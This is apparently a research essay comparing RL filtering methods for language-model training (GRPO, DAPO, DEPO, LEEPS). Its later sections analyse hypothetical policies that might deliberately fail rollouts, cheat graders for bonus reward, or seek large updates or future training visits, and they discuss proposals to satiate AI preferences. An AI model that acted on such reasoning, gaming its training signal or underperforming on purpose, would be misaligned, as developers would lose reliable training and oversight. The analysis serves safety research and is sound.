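GRPO and DAPO both learn from 6.7 times as many groups from the harder kind of prompt as from the easier kind. Redrawing makes the two numbers equal, but it uses most of its rollouts to find rare failures on prompts that the policy almost always solves.

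Xu and Ding calculate the cost of a version that draws single answers until it has seen both outcomes. Waiting for a success takes 1/p draws on average, and waiting for a failure takes 1/(1 − p). The first draw counts towards both, so the expected total is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

The expected number of rollouts needed to get both a success and a failure is 10.1 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and about 100 at 99%. This figure has been used to argue that dynamic sampling is inefficient, but it does not apply to DAPO, which samples 16 rollouts for a prompt and then moves on. Stopping at the first mixed result would also make the groups lopsided. On a mastered prompt, a typical group would be a long run of successes followed by one failure.

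AR3PO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, samples up to eight answers per prompt in stages and stops after the first stage that produces a correct one. If all eight are wrong, it adds a correct answer to the same prompt from earlier in training, which raises the group's average reward and gives the wrong answers negative advantages. It sampled about four answers for each prompt with a success rate above 80%, and about seven for each prompt with a rate below 20%.

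AR3PO therefore has the opposite effect on mastered prompts. At a success rate of 99%, four answers all succeed 96% of the time, while eight all succeed 92% of the time, so AR3PO catches even fewer of the remaining failures than GRPO does. It still matched DAPO's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with roughly a quarter of the rollouts. With one model, AR3PO scored 43.1% and DAPO 42.9%, and with another, both scored 27.8%.

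### Whether the filter amplifies failures

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that DAPO's filter distorts what the policy learns. Their theorem compares an answer's average advantage across all groups with its average across the groups that survive the filter.

A correct answer ends up in a uniform group only if its G − 1 siblings are correct too, which happens with probability p^(G−1). Its advantage is then zero. Leaving these zeros out of the average multiplies it by

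α⁺ = 1 / (1 − p^(G−1))

By the same reasoning, the average advantage of a wrong answer grows by

α⁻ = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, α⁺ is almost exactly 1 and α⁻ is 1.92. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the filter strengthens the penalty for failure more than the encouragement for a rare success. They argue that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled when it should build on the right ones.

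The formulas are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because the filter also changes how many correct and wrong answers remain. At a 10% success rate, 57% of the groups of eight are mixed, and correct answers make up 17.6% of the answers in those groups, compared with 10% of all answers.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of the batch | × 1.76 | × 0.92 |
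| Change in average advantage | × 1.00 | × 1.92 |
| Change in total push | × 1.76 | × 1.76 |

The filter doesn't change any individual advantage, but it removes groups whose advantages are all zero. Averaged over the remaining groups, the total push from successes and the total push from failures therefore both grow by a factor of 1/0.57. Only 57% of the prompt's groups survive, which cancels this factor. The refill then scales up every prompt equally.

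On mastered prompts the asymmetry reverses. At a success rate of 99% with groups of 16, the average advantage of a success is about 0.04 across all groups and 0.27 across the surviving ones, a factor of 7.1. The average rises because the filter removes uniform groups, where a success gets no advantage anyway. A success alongside one failure gets an advantage of 0.26 with or without the filter. Someone who looked only at the filtered batch might therefore wrongly conclude that dynamic sampling had restored reinforcement for mastered tasks.

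Gan and colleagues' remedy is to double the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised DAPO's average accuracy from 34.6% to 39.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.5% to 46.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains can be explained without the theorem. In a group of 16 with two correct answers, the positive advantages add up to 5.3 and the negative ones to −5.3, so they sum to zero, as GRPO's rule requires. Doubling the positive ones breaks that balance and gives rare successes extra weight. This may well be a good idea, but it does not correct any bias that the filter introduced.

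### How much dynamic sampling helps

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on Countdown, the number game from Gupta's project, with groups of eight. Accuracy peaked at around step 75. After that, the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it, even though it scored higher on the training objective. Each training step also took over 25% longer with dynamic sampling.

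Lian's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare, so the best of those gets a positive advantage. DAPO's rule cannot do this because it keeps or discards whole groups. Also, with a purely binary reward, the remaining wrong answers would all score the same and have zero advantage. Either the experiment tested a different filter or the explanation does not describe the filter it tested, and the result is hard to use as evidence about DAPO until we know which. Lian's comparison on general benchmarks doesn't help, since it includes DAPO only with dynamic sampling switched off.

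Overfitting is a more plausible reason why the filter might not help on such a task. In an unfiltered batch, the reward gradient fades as the policy masters more prompts. Refilling keeps every batch full of mixed groups, which come from the shrinking set of prompts that the policy still gets wrong. It also takes the policy through the training set faster. With DAPO's 17,000 problems and a 40% survival rate, one pass takes about 13 updates instead of 33. If a small model has already learned a narrow task as well as it can, more of the same signal could make it overfit. Lian's experiment did not test this.

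Two other comparisons changed little except the filter. Zhang and colleagues gave GRPO and DAPO the same values for the training settings they share. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used dynamic sampling as a baseline for its own method, with 256 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt. The table sets their results beside DAPO's. The scores are average accuracies in per cent, and the sets of benchmarks differ.

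| Comparison | Model | Without filter | With filter | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, AIME 2024 only | Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 50 | more, number not given |
| Zhang and colleagues, four benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 42.9 | 3 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, four benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.5 | 27.8 | 3 times |
| Liang and colleagues, six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.0 | 38.0 | 2.2 times |
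| Liang and colleagues, six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2 | 45.6 | 2.1 times |

The filter raised scores in every row, but by less than a point and a half outside DAPO's own result. Part of the difference comes from the choice of test. On AIME 2024 alone, the gains in the four smaller runs were 1.7, 2.5, 0 and 4.8 points, so DAPO's eight-point gain is high but less of an outlier than the averages suggest. DAPO's model was also much larger, and a longer run on a fixed set of problems leaves more saturated prompts for the filter to remove.

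None of these comparisons gave plain GRPO as many rollouts as dynamic sampling used. Xu and Ding point out that published training curves usually count learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps can be several times higher. A method that reaches a given accuracy in fewer learning steps may still have generated more answers.

Dynamic sampling increases time by a smaller proportion than it increases rollouts, as DAPO's developers predicted, but the added time isn't negligible. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with the Qwen model, generating three times as many answers doubled the generation time per step, from about 250 to 500 seconds. In Liang and colleagues' runs, generating slightly more than twice as many rollouts lengthened training by 53% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one.

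The results are consistent with dynamic sampling acting as a larger effective batch. It usually helps a little and uses a good deal of computation. Only one result, on 30 problems, supports the claim that it helps a lot.

### Skipping a prompt before any rollout

Dynamic sampling can identify a uniform group only after the policy has generated every answer in it. Several methods try to predict which groups will be uniform, to avoid that computation. Xu and Ding mention one of them, GRESO, which uses a prompt's rewards from earlier in training to skip it before the policy generates any answers.

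Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, train a second, much smaller network to make the prediction. Their method, DEPO, uses BERT, an older language model that reads text but does not write it. BERT reads a problem and estimates the share of answers the current policy would get right. It learns from the results of rollouts that training already produces. DEPO does not use BERT to filter problems for the first 100 steps, while BERT is learning, because its early predictions would exclude useful ones. After that, DEPO trains the policy only on problems with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%.

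This band is much narrower than the range DAPO's filter keeps. At a true success rate of 85%, 73% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, and GRPO and DAPO would learn from all of them. DEPO skips such a problem every time if its estimate is accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the skipped problems would have produced mixed groups. DEPO therefore steers training towards problems of middling difficulty, which DAPO's filter only appears to do.

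The narrower band did not hurt accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% with GRPO and 39.8% with the full DAPO method. Replacing dynamic sampling with DEPO and keeping DAPO's other techniques raised the average to 40.3%. Training with DEPO took 530 hours of processor time, about the same as plain GRPO, compared with 905 for DAPO. These results show that DEPO can replace dynamic sampling and use less processor time, but not how much either adds to DAPO's other techniques, because no run used those techniques without a filter.

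Liang and colleagues' method, LEEPS, predicts from past results instead of training a separate network. It sorts candidate prompts into two pools. The "exploit" pool holds prompts whose latest group was mixed. LEEPS samples each of these prompts with a weight of a(1 − a), where a is the share of correct answers in its latest group. A prompt with four successes out of eight has a weight of 0.25, and one with seven out of eight has 0.11.

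The "explore" pool holds prompts that the policy has never tried and prompts whose latest group was uniform. LEEPS ranks each of these by

(1 − 2|â − 0.5|) / √(n + 1)

where n is the number of times it has already chosen the prompt. The estimate â comes from the success rates of similar prompts, and LEEPS judges similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the texts. A new prompt whose neighbours succeed 60% of the time scores 0.8. A prompt that LEEPS has chosen three times, with neighbours that succeed 95% of the time, scores 0.05.

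LEEPS then divides the batch between the pools so that a target share of groups, for example 90%, should be mixed. With that target, if 95% of recent groups from the exploit pool and 60% from the explore pool were mixed, about one prompt in seven would come from the explore pool. The split stays within a fixed range, which keeps some exploration going.

LEEPS, using the same number of rollouts as plain GRPO, averaged 39.2% for the smaller model and 47.5% for the larger, against 38.0% and 45.6% for dynamic sampling. Liang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that dynamic sampling accepts any mixed group, however lopsided. Its batches contained a smaller share of groups with success rates between 30% and 70%.

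### Graded, discarded or never sampled

Under all of these methods, success on a mastered prompt brings no reinforcement. The methods differ in whether the policy earns a reward and in what else can happen to the prompt.

| | Zero advantage (GRPO) | Discarded (DAPO) | Never sampled (DEPO, LEEPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy answer and earn a reward? | yes | yes | no |
| Does the group take up a place in the update? | yes | no | no |
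| Can a KL penalty or entropy bonus act on it? | yes | no | no |
| When does training notice a lapse? | when a group contains a failure | when a group contains a failure | after the selector picks the prompt again |

Neither a discarded group nor a skipped prompt reaches the optimiser, but they differ in whether the policy attempts the prompt. With dynamic sampling it still does, and a single failure among 16 answers is enough to bring the group into training. If mastered prompts are skipped instead, the policy no longer answers them, so it gets neither reward nor reinforcement from them.

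Skipping also weakens GRPO's automatic recovery when a mastered skill decays. If the success rate on a prompt falls to 90%, GRPO and DAPO start learning from most of its groups again. DEPO would keep skipping the prompt until the predicted rate fell to 80%, and the prediction might lag the true rate because the estimator gets no new results from prompts it excludes. LEEPS keeps such prompts in its explore pool and can sample them again, but each time a prompt gets eight successes, its score drops and it becomes less likely to be sampled again.

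## Whether a reinforcement-seeker would care about succeeding on a mastered task

A reinforcement-seeker would still have a reason to care about succeeding on a mastered task. When all the other rollouts in its group succeed, a successful rollout gets an advantage of zero, but a failed one gets a negative advantage.

Suppose that a policy partway through a rollout can choose whether to succeed or fail, and that it seeks only the highest possible advantage for that rollout. It therefore prefers +1 to 0 and 0 to −1. The payoffs below are derived from GRPO's advantage formula, not taken from a published result.

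### If the siblings' results are fixed

In a group of eight rollouts, suppose k of one rollout's seven siblings succeed. That rollout's advantage is √((7 − k)/(k + 1)) if it succeeds and −√(k/(8 − k)) if it fails.

| Siblings that succeed | Advantage of success | Advantage of failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −1.73 | 2.11 |
| 4 | +0.77 | −1.00 | 1.77 |
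| 2 | +1.29 | −0.58 | 1.87 |
| 0 | +2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |

Success is better than failure in every row. When all seven siblings succeed, the formula gives success zero and failure the largest penalty it can produce in a group of this size, so a reinforcement-seeker would still have a reason to succeed.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the difference between success and failure, but not its sign. Without the division, success has an advantage of (7 − k)/8 and failure has an advantage of −k/8. The difference is 7/8 in every row because switching from failure to success raises the rollout's reward by 1 and the group's mean by 1/8. RLOO leaves the rollout's own reward out of the baseline, which makes the difference 1. A baseline that excludes the rollout's own result lowers both advantages by the same amount, so it can reduce the advantage for success to zero without making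 failure any more attractive.

In practice, a model cannot tell during a rollout how the sibling rollouts will turn out. If each sibling succeeds 99% of the time, the expected advantage is +0.03 for a success and −2.58 for a failure. If each succeeds 50% of the time, the expected advantages are +0.93 and −0.93. A reinforcement-seeker trained with GRPO would therefore lose more by being careless on the mastered task. Each percentage point of reliability it gave up would reduce its expected advantage by about 0.026 there, compared with 0.019 on the task its siblings solve half the time. A reward-seeker would lose 0.01 of expected reward per percentage point on either task.

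The advantage only approximates reinforcement, because clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers observes that beyond this limit a higher return no longer brings more reinforcement. A policy that cared about the actual change in its weights might therefore discount the largest numbers in the table. That would narrow some of the differences, but a penalty would still be worse than no update. A policy that valued positive reinforcement and ignored penalties would have almost nothing at stake on a mastered task, but it would want something other than a high signed advantage.

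### What dynamic sampling changes

*DAPO* samples rollouts in groups of sixteen. Suppose fifteen in a group succeed. If the sixteenth also succeeds, DAPO discards the group. If it fails, the group enters the batch, where the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26.

A lone failure therefore gives the other rollouts in its group reinforcement they would not otherwise have had, and is the only one to receive a negative advantage. A policy that seeks a high advantage for this rollout alone has no reason to fail deliberately. The rollout's advantage is the same as under GRPO, because the filter removes only groups in which it would have been zero anyway.

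### If the siblings move with it

So far we have treated the other rollouts' results as fixed, but all the rollouts in a group come from the same weights and the same prompt. If the policy's reasoning leads it to fail on purpose in one rollout, it may well do the same in the others.

The advantages in a group sum to zero, and the rollouts are interchangeable before sampling. Each rollout's expected advantage is therefore zero, whatever the policy's success rate. The table shows this for groups of eight.

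| Policy's success rate | Expected advantage of a success | Expected advantage of a failure | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.09 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.93 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.23 | −2.09 | 0 |
| 99% | +0.03 | −2.58 | 0 |

As the success rate rises, successes become more common but each earns less reinforcement, while failures become rarer but each is penalized more. These effects cancel exactly, so expected reinforcement stays the same. A reinforcement-seeker that saw itself as setting the success rate for all eight rollouts at once would therefore have no reason to prefer 99% to 10%. A reward-seeker in the same position would choose 100%, because its expected reward is the success rate.

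Philosophers have long disputed which of these viewpoints a rational agent should take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal theory evaluates an option by the outcomes that causally depend on it, not by those it is merely evidence for. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contrasts this with evidential decision theory, which also requires the background facts in a decision to be probabilistically independent of the choice. Because nothing written in one rollout affects its siblings, a causal reasoner treats their results as fixed and tries to succeed. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what the siblings are choosing.

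Even so, an evidential reasoner would be indifferent only in an extreme case. GRPO never gives a success a negative advantage or a failure a positive one, so learning that it will succeed can never be worse news for the policy than learning that it will fail. Without the division by the standard deviation, the difference in expected advantage between the two is

7/8 × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two rollouts, as the policy sees it. The difference is zero only when ρ is 1, which means that the rollouts always all succeed or all fail together.

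On a mastered task, ρ is usually small. If the policy knows that its success rate is 99%, it learns nothing new about its siblings from one slip, and ρ is zero. If it thinks its rate is equally likely to be 90% or 100%, ρ is about 0.05 and the difference is 0.83. ρ can be much higher for deliberate failure, since the siblings may be considering it too. Suppose the policy considers both decisions equally likely beforehand and expects any given sibling to decide the same way 95% of the time. Then ρ is 0.9 and the difference is only 0.09, though it still favours success.

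### Which kind of reasoning training favours

Redwood Research's essay says in a footnote that reinforcement learning in theory selects for causal reasoners. The essay is discussing whether an AI that had seized control of its reward would reward the earlier actions that helped it do so, but the same argument applies to rollouts in GRPO. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a rollout gets no credit for its siblings' choices, even when it makes a choice that would benefit everyone if they all made it.

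*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note, demonstrates this with Kimi K2.6, a large language model. The prompts describe games between the model and another instance of itself. In the standard version, each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The experimenters sampled sixteen rollouts per prompt and scored each by its average result against the other fifteen. For example, if twelve of the sixteen cooperate, a defector averages 1.6 points and a cooperator 0.47. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though rollouts average 1 point when all cooperate and 0 when all defect.

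After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions about such attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two moved the other way. The experimenters designed the games to make the effect easy to observe, and they say they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

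Part of the theory behind the footnote comes from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which studies situations where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor that knows the agent's policy decides whether to fill a closed box. Whatever the policy, also taking a second, open box adds 5 to the expected reward. Yet an agent that always takes only the closed box earns 10, while one that always takes both earns 5.

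Agents that learn a value for each action can provably settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one where every action the agent takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, this rules out the policy that earns the most. The proof does not cover policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which were left for future work. Kimi's training used a variant of GRPO and still moved in the direction the theorem would suggest.

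On a mastered task, only a policy that always succeeds passes the same test. A policy that sometimes fails is not ratifiable, because success would have been the better action. A policy that always fails is not ratifiable either, because a lone success would get an advantage of +2.65. Even so, every success rate gives the same expected advantage.

In the prisoner's dilemma, causal reasoners earn less than they would if they all cooperated. They have no such loss here, because a group can't gain extra reinforcement to share, however its members behave. The dispute between causal and evidential reasoning therefore matters less than it first appears. It would matter more if either view favoured failure, but the causal view favours success and the evidential view is at worst indifferent between the two.

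That is fortunate, since it is unclear how a capable model would reason. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Unlike causal decision theory, that theory often recommends cooperating with copies of oneself. A model's stated opinions may not predict what it does, but these answers give no sign that training has already made leading models causal reasoners.

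If the policy assumed its rollouts would all succeed or all fail together, it would expect the same reinforcement either way, so a slight preference for shorter answers could decide whether it solved the task at all. If it instead treated the sibling rollouts as fixed, that preference would have to outweigh an expected loss of 2.61.

### The indifference that remains

Neither way of reasoning gives a reinforcement-seeker a preference between two equally reliable ways of succeeding. If an honest solution and a shortcut both earn a reward of 1, they get the same advantage, even in mixed groups. A reward-seeker would be just as indifferent between them.

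The two motives can favor different behavior when correct answers earn different rewards, as they do under DAPO's length penalty. An overlong correct answer earns less reward, so a reward-seeker has a reason to be brief. But if all fifteen siblings are correct too, DAPO discards the group and the penalty doesn't affect the weights. If each sibling has a 99% chance of being correct, this happens 86% of the time. A reinforcement-seeker would therefore have much less reason to shorten its answers on mastered tasks than on tasks where some siblings usually fail. Under plain GRPO the opposite would hold, because a lone overlong answer among short correct ones is penalized as heavily as a failure would be.

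A reinforcement-seeker would also be indifferent between attempting a mastered task and never seeing it. If each attempt and its siblings succeed 99% of the time, the expected advantage is zero, and if training skips the prompt, there is no update. A reward-seeker that wanted to maximize total reward would prefer to keep the prompt, which earns an average of 0.99 points per attempt. Methods such as DEPO and LEEPS, which mostly stop sampling such prompts, would deprive the reward-seeker of an easy source of reward but would not change the reinforcement-seeker's expected reinforcement.

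Once a prompt comes up in training, a model can't avoid being sampled by refusing the task. The grader will normally score a refusal as a failure and give it the same penalty as a wrong answer.

### Paying a policy that wants reinforcement

The difference between a zero payoff and a satisfied preference matters for a proposal to give AIs some of what they want. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences are easy to satisfy and that refusing to do so creates needless conflict. It proposes that developers find out what the AI wants and provide it throughout deployment, unless they catch the AI undermining their control.

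The essay's example is an AI called Alex that wants developers to compute a gradient update with a reward of 1 but does not care whether anyone uses the updated weights. Developers give Alex that reward at the end of each task, plus a small bonus for good work. They compute the update but leave the deployed model unchanged. Alex then has little to gain from seizing control of its reward, and it could lose the guaranteed reward by trying. According to the essay, an AI that wanted its behaviour positively reinforced could be nearly as cheap to satisfy, provided it didn't need the reinforced weights to be used for important work. The essay estimates that computing gradients for every output would raise the cost of running the model by about 70%.

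What a reinforcement-seeker gains from success depends on how developers turn the reward into an update. With no baseline, a reward of 1 gives an advantage of +1. With GRPO, if every rollout in the group receives a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, so a reinforcement-seeker would gain nothing, even though a reward-seeker would get the full reward it wanted.

Suppose every cooperative rollout gets a reward of 0.9, and those that complete the task get a further 0.1. A reward-seeker that cooperates can then get most of the reward without completing the task. But GRPO discards the level and scale of the rewards, so four rollouts at 1 and four at 0.9 have advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards were 1 and 0. The guaranteed 0.9 doesn't affect the advantages, so a reinforcement-seeker has as much reason to cheat for the bonus as it would under ordinary grading.

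The guarantee does have an effect when developers catch a rollout misbehaving and give it a reward of 0. If four rollouts get 1, three get 0.9 and one gets 0, their advantages are +0.51, +0.20 and −2.62 respectively. The cooperative rollouts then have positive advantages, but only because another rollout in the group was caught, which makes the guarantee a poor basis for a bargain.

Developers could still reinforce success on a mastered task by setting the advantage to a positive constant, regardless of how the other rollouts for the same prompt scored. The update would then be the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by that constant, which is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the policy's own answer. They would need to apply each update to a separate copy of the weights, because if they reinforced many answers equally on one copy, the updates would cancel on average and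 the policy's general habits would not be reinforced.

A running baseline, such as the one in Single-stream Policy Optimization, would motivate a reinforcement-seeker only for a while, because each further reward of 1 would produce a smaller update. The AI would be like an employee who receives only the amount by which this month's salary exceeds the average of past months.

It is also harder to say how much reinforcement would be enough than how much reward would be. Reward often has a natural maximum, but developers can always make an update larger by raising the constant, so a policy that always wanted more reinforcement could not be satisfied with a small amount. Redwood Research's footnote on clipping suggests one way to avoid this problem, since a policy trained under such limits might come to value return only up to a point, though it is unknown whether this would happen.

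Offering reward to an AI that seeks reinforcement could also mislead developers about what they had built. The proposal relies partly on experiments in which the AI chooses between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. A reinforcement-seeker might take the gamble however large a group-wide reward the developers guaranteed, because a reward shared by the whole group gives it no reinforcement. The developers could then wrongly conclude that its appetite was dangerously large.

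### A guaranteed score that is meant to produce indifference

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal that aims for indifference from the start. Flawed graders sometimes reward cheating, and training on them may give a model dangerous motives. It proposes preparing the model beforehand so that training instead strengthens a fairly harmless motive, the desire to score well on the current task. The name refers to the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

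In deployment, developers would set the scoring function to return the maximum, 1, for any benign action and tell the model so. Since no permitted action could improve its score, the model's desire for a high score would stop influencing what it does. Whatever other motives it had, ideally including a wish to be helpful, would then determine its behavior.

The score here is the number that the developers' function assigns to the output, not a stored value or a change in the weights. The essay compares it to a grade that a student has earned under the marking scheme even if the teacher loses the gradebook. This makes the motive easy to satisfy, because the developers only need to choose the function and be believed.

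The table compares this guarantee with a mastered task and with a fixed amount of reinforcement. Each cell gives the payoff for success and then for failure in a group of eight where all seven siblings succeed.

| | Reward-seeker | Reinforcement-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 1, 0 | 0, −2.65 |
| Every rollout scores 1 whatever it does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ordinary grading, but a fixed advantage of +1 | 1, 0 | +1, +1 |

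A guaranteed score removes the difference between success and failure for both kinds of policy, but it gives the reinforcement-seeker nothing it values. Removing the difference may be enough for the spillway proposal, which aims to stop the motive from affecting how the model does its task. The satiation proposal also needs the AI to value what it already has, so that it has something to lose by rebelling.

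*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test with Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The experimenters trained it with GRPO, in groups of eight, on programming problems with one wrong test case. A correct program failed that test, but the prompt listed all the tests, so the model could earn full marks by writing the expected outputs into its program. During training, the prompt told the model that its desire for score was unsatisfied. On held-out problems, the prompt said the desire was satisfied, and the model cheated less.

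This worked only if the experimenters first fine-tuned the model on examples of the intended reasoning. Without this fine-tuning, it cheated as much on the held-out problems as in training. A commenter also notes that the model may have learned to cheat under one prompt and not under another, without any change in its goals.

The test would not distinguish a reward-seeker from a reinforcement-seeker, because if a model believes that its score is guaranteed, cheating brings it neither more reward nor more reinforcement. Ordinary grading with a fixed update would distinguish them, because only the reward-seeker would still have a reason to cheat.

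## Whether it would prefer mixed outcomes, and whether training would keep that preference

A policy that wants the highest advantage for its own rollout has no reason to fail on a mastered task, because a lone failure gets the lowest advantage in its group. But a policy could instead want large updates in either direction, count gains and ignore losses, or care about future rounds of training. Some of these policies would prefer groups that contain failures, and a few would fail on purpose to get them.

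### Large updates in either direction

Let m be the share of a group's rollouts that succeed. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each failure has −√(m/(1 − m)). Dropping the signs and averaging over the group gives

mean |A| = 2√(m(1 − m))

This is zero when all the rollouts succeed or all fail, and it peaks at 1 when exactly half succeed.

Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, prove the same result for rewards of +1 and −1 and use it to derive an upper bound on the size of the reward-driven gradient. The bound is highest when half the answers succeed, but an evenly split group can still produce a small update if its answers push the weights in directions that mostly cancel.

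In a group of eight, the mean size of the advantages is 1.00 with four successes, 0.87 with six, 0.66 with seven and 0 with eight. A single failure is therefore enough to reach about two-thirds of the maximum. A policy that preferred large updates would have much more reason to avoid a unanimous group than to aim for exactly four successes.

Suppose this policy treats its siblings' results as fixed. If all seven succeed, failing brings an advantage of size 2.65 and succeeding brings none, so it fails. In general, it chooses the outcome that fewer siblings have, so it fails whenever at least four of the seven succeed. If every rollout chooses this way, the only stable success rate is one half. At 99%, the expected size is 2.58 for a failure and 0.03 for a success, so rollouts would switch to failing. At 50%, it is 0.93 for both, so no rollout gains by switching. A policy that saw itself as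 setting one success rate for the whole group would also choose one half.

It would be strange for a model to like updates of either sign, since a negative update makes the behaviour that earned it rarer. Writers on the subject usually have positive updates in mind. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses tests that offer a model reward for behaving badly, and notes that a model might care about gradient updates reinforcing its behaviour. Such a model would have no incentive to take the offer if the developers then trained against the bad behaviour, but a model that liked updates of either sign would still take it.

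Some training methods would give this policy a second reason to prefer mixed results. Jiang and colleagues' method, VIGOR, starts with two rollouts for every prompt in the batch. It keeps the half of the prompts whose rewards vary most and gives each of them four more rollouts, then keeps half of those and gives each eight more, and so on for four rounds. A prompt kept through every round gets 30 rollouts, while one dropped after the first gets two. The average is eight per prompt, the same as in the GRPO runs used for comparison. Mixed results would therefore bring the policy more updates as well as larger ones. In their mathematics experiments, VIGOR reached a target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than the alternatives, so developers have a practical reason to use something like it.

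### Counting gains and ignoring losses

The positive advantages in a group add up to the same size as the negative ones, so a policy that counts only the positive ones gets an average of √(m(1 − m)), half the earlier figure. This average still peaks when half the samples succeed. Whether the policy would aim for that mix depends on how it reasons about the other samples in its group.

If the model treats the results of sibling attempts as fixed, succeeding is never worse than failing. A success has a positive advantage if any sibling fails and zero advantage if none does, while a failure always counts as zero. On a mastered task, though, the expected gain from succeeding is so small that almost any competing motive could outweigh it.

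If the policy treats its choice as setting one success rate for all eight rollouts, it prefers 50%. The expected gain per rollout is then 0.46, compared with 0.21 at 90%, 0.03 at 99% and nothing at 100%. To get this mix, it would have to leave each result to chance, which random sampling makes possible. If it firmly decided to succeed or to fail, the other rollouts would decide the same. A policy that counts only gains would try to succeed if it reasons causally, but would want to fail half the time if it reasons evidentially. This difference in reasoning matters little to a policy that also counts losses.

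A policy might also count gains to any rollout in its group. Failing can then increase the total it counts, even if the siblings' results are fixed. When seven siblings succeed, the eighth rollout's failure gives each of them +0.38, a total gain of 2.65. The failed rollout loses the same amount, but the policy doesn't count that loss.

### Doing better than the siblings

The "zero-sum" seeker that Redwood Research describes aims to outscore the other attempts in its group. In a group of eight, its preferred outcome is to be the only success, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. On a mastered task, all eight attempts succeed, so its advantage is zero.

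This policy prefers mixed outcomes in which the other rollouts are the ones that fail. But all eight rollouts come from the same policy, so each tries to succeed, and when they all do, each has an advantage of zero. In ordinary training, one rollout cannot affect another, so this zero-sum preference leads to the same behaviour as a simple preference for success, and training cannot favour either preference over the other.

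Redwood Research adds that such AIs might be less likely to collude with one another. It also suggests that the rivalry could extend beyond a single prompt in algorithms such as PPO. These algorithms train one reward-predicting network on all prompts, so a success on one prompt can raise the baseline for similar ones.

### Choosing which task to attempt

Suppose a policy can pick the prompt that its whole group will receive. If it expects its own attempt to succeed, its expected advantage is largest on a prompt where the other attempts rarely succeed. A success has an expected advantage of +2.09 on a task with a 10% success rate, but +0.03 on one with a 99% rate. A policy that sought reward instead would choose the easier task, because its expected reward is higher.

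The policy's preference for hard tasks depends on its confidence that this attempt will beat the average. If this attempt is as likely to succeed as the others in its group, its expected advantage is zero on every task. A policy that ignored negative advantages would then choose a task with a success rate near one half, where the expected gain is 0.46, over one with a rate of 10%, where it is 0.21.

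The incentive reverses if the policy chooses separately in each rollout, after the prompt arrives. Suppose the prompt offers two problems, either of which earns full marks. The policy solves the easy one 99% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, and it attempts each in four of the eight rollouts. The most likely result is that the four easy attempts succeed and the four hard ones fail. The easy attempts then get advantages of +1 and the hard ones −1. GRPO compares each rollout with the whole group, regardless of which problem the other rollouts attempted, so a policy seeking high advantage would choose the easy problem. The update would weaken any preference the policy had for hard problems.

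### Looking ahead to later training

If developers skip prompts on which the policy has a record of unanimous success, as GRESO does and LEEPS mostly does, an occasional failure keeps a prompt in use. This changes the incentives again for a policy that cares about later training steps.

How much the policy gains from extra visits to the prompt depends on how that gain is measured. The signed advantages in every future group sum to zero, so their total over all the policy's rollouts stays the same however often the prompt is revisited. If the measure is only the positive advantages, or the size of the updates, the policy gains from each later group that contains a failure.

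A reward-seeker with the same concern for later steps has an even simpler reason to fail. It loses one point of reward by failing once, and if that brings the prompt back for another eight attempts, it can earn up to eight points. This incentive comes from that concern and from skipping prompts based on their past results, and it doesn't require wanting reinforcement. DAPO's filter doesn't create it, because DAPO keeps sampling a prompt no matter how often its groups have been unanimous.

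Training does not reward either kind of policy for looking ahead. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. If a failure brings a benefit only when the prompt is sampled again, that benefit falls outside the episode. GRPO gives the failed rollout a negative advantage and does not later credit it for the updates that follow.

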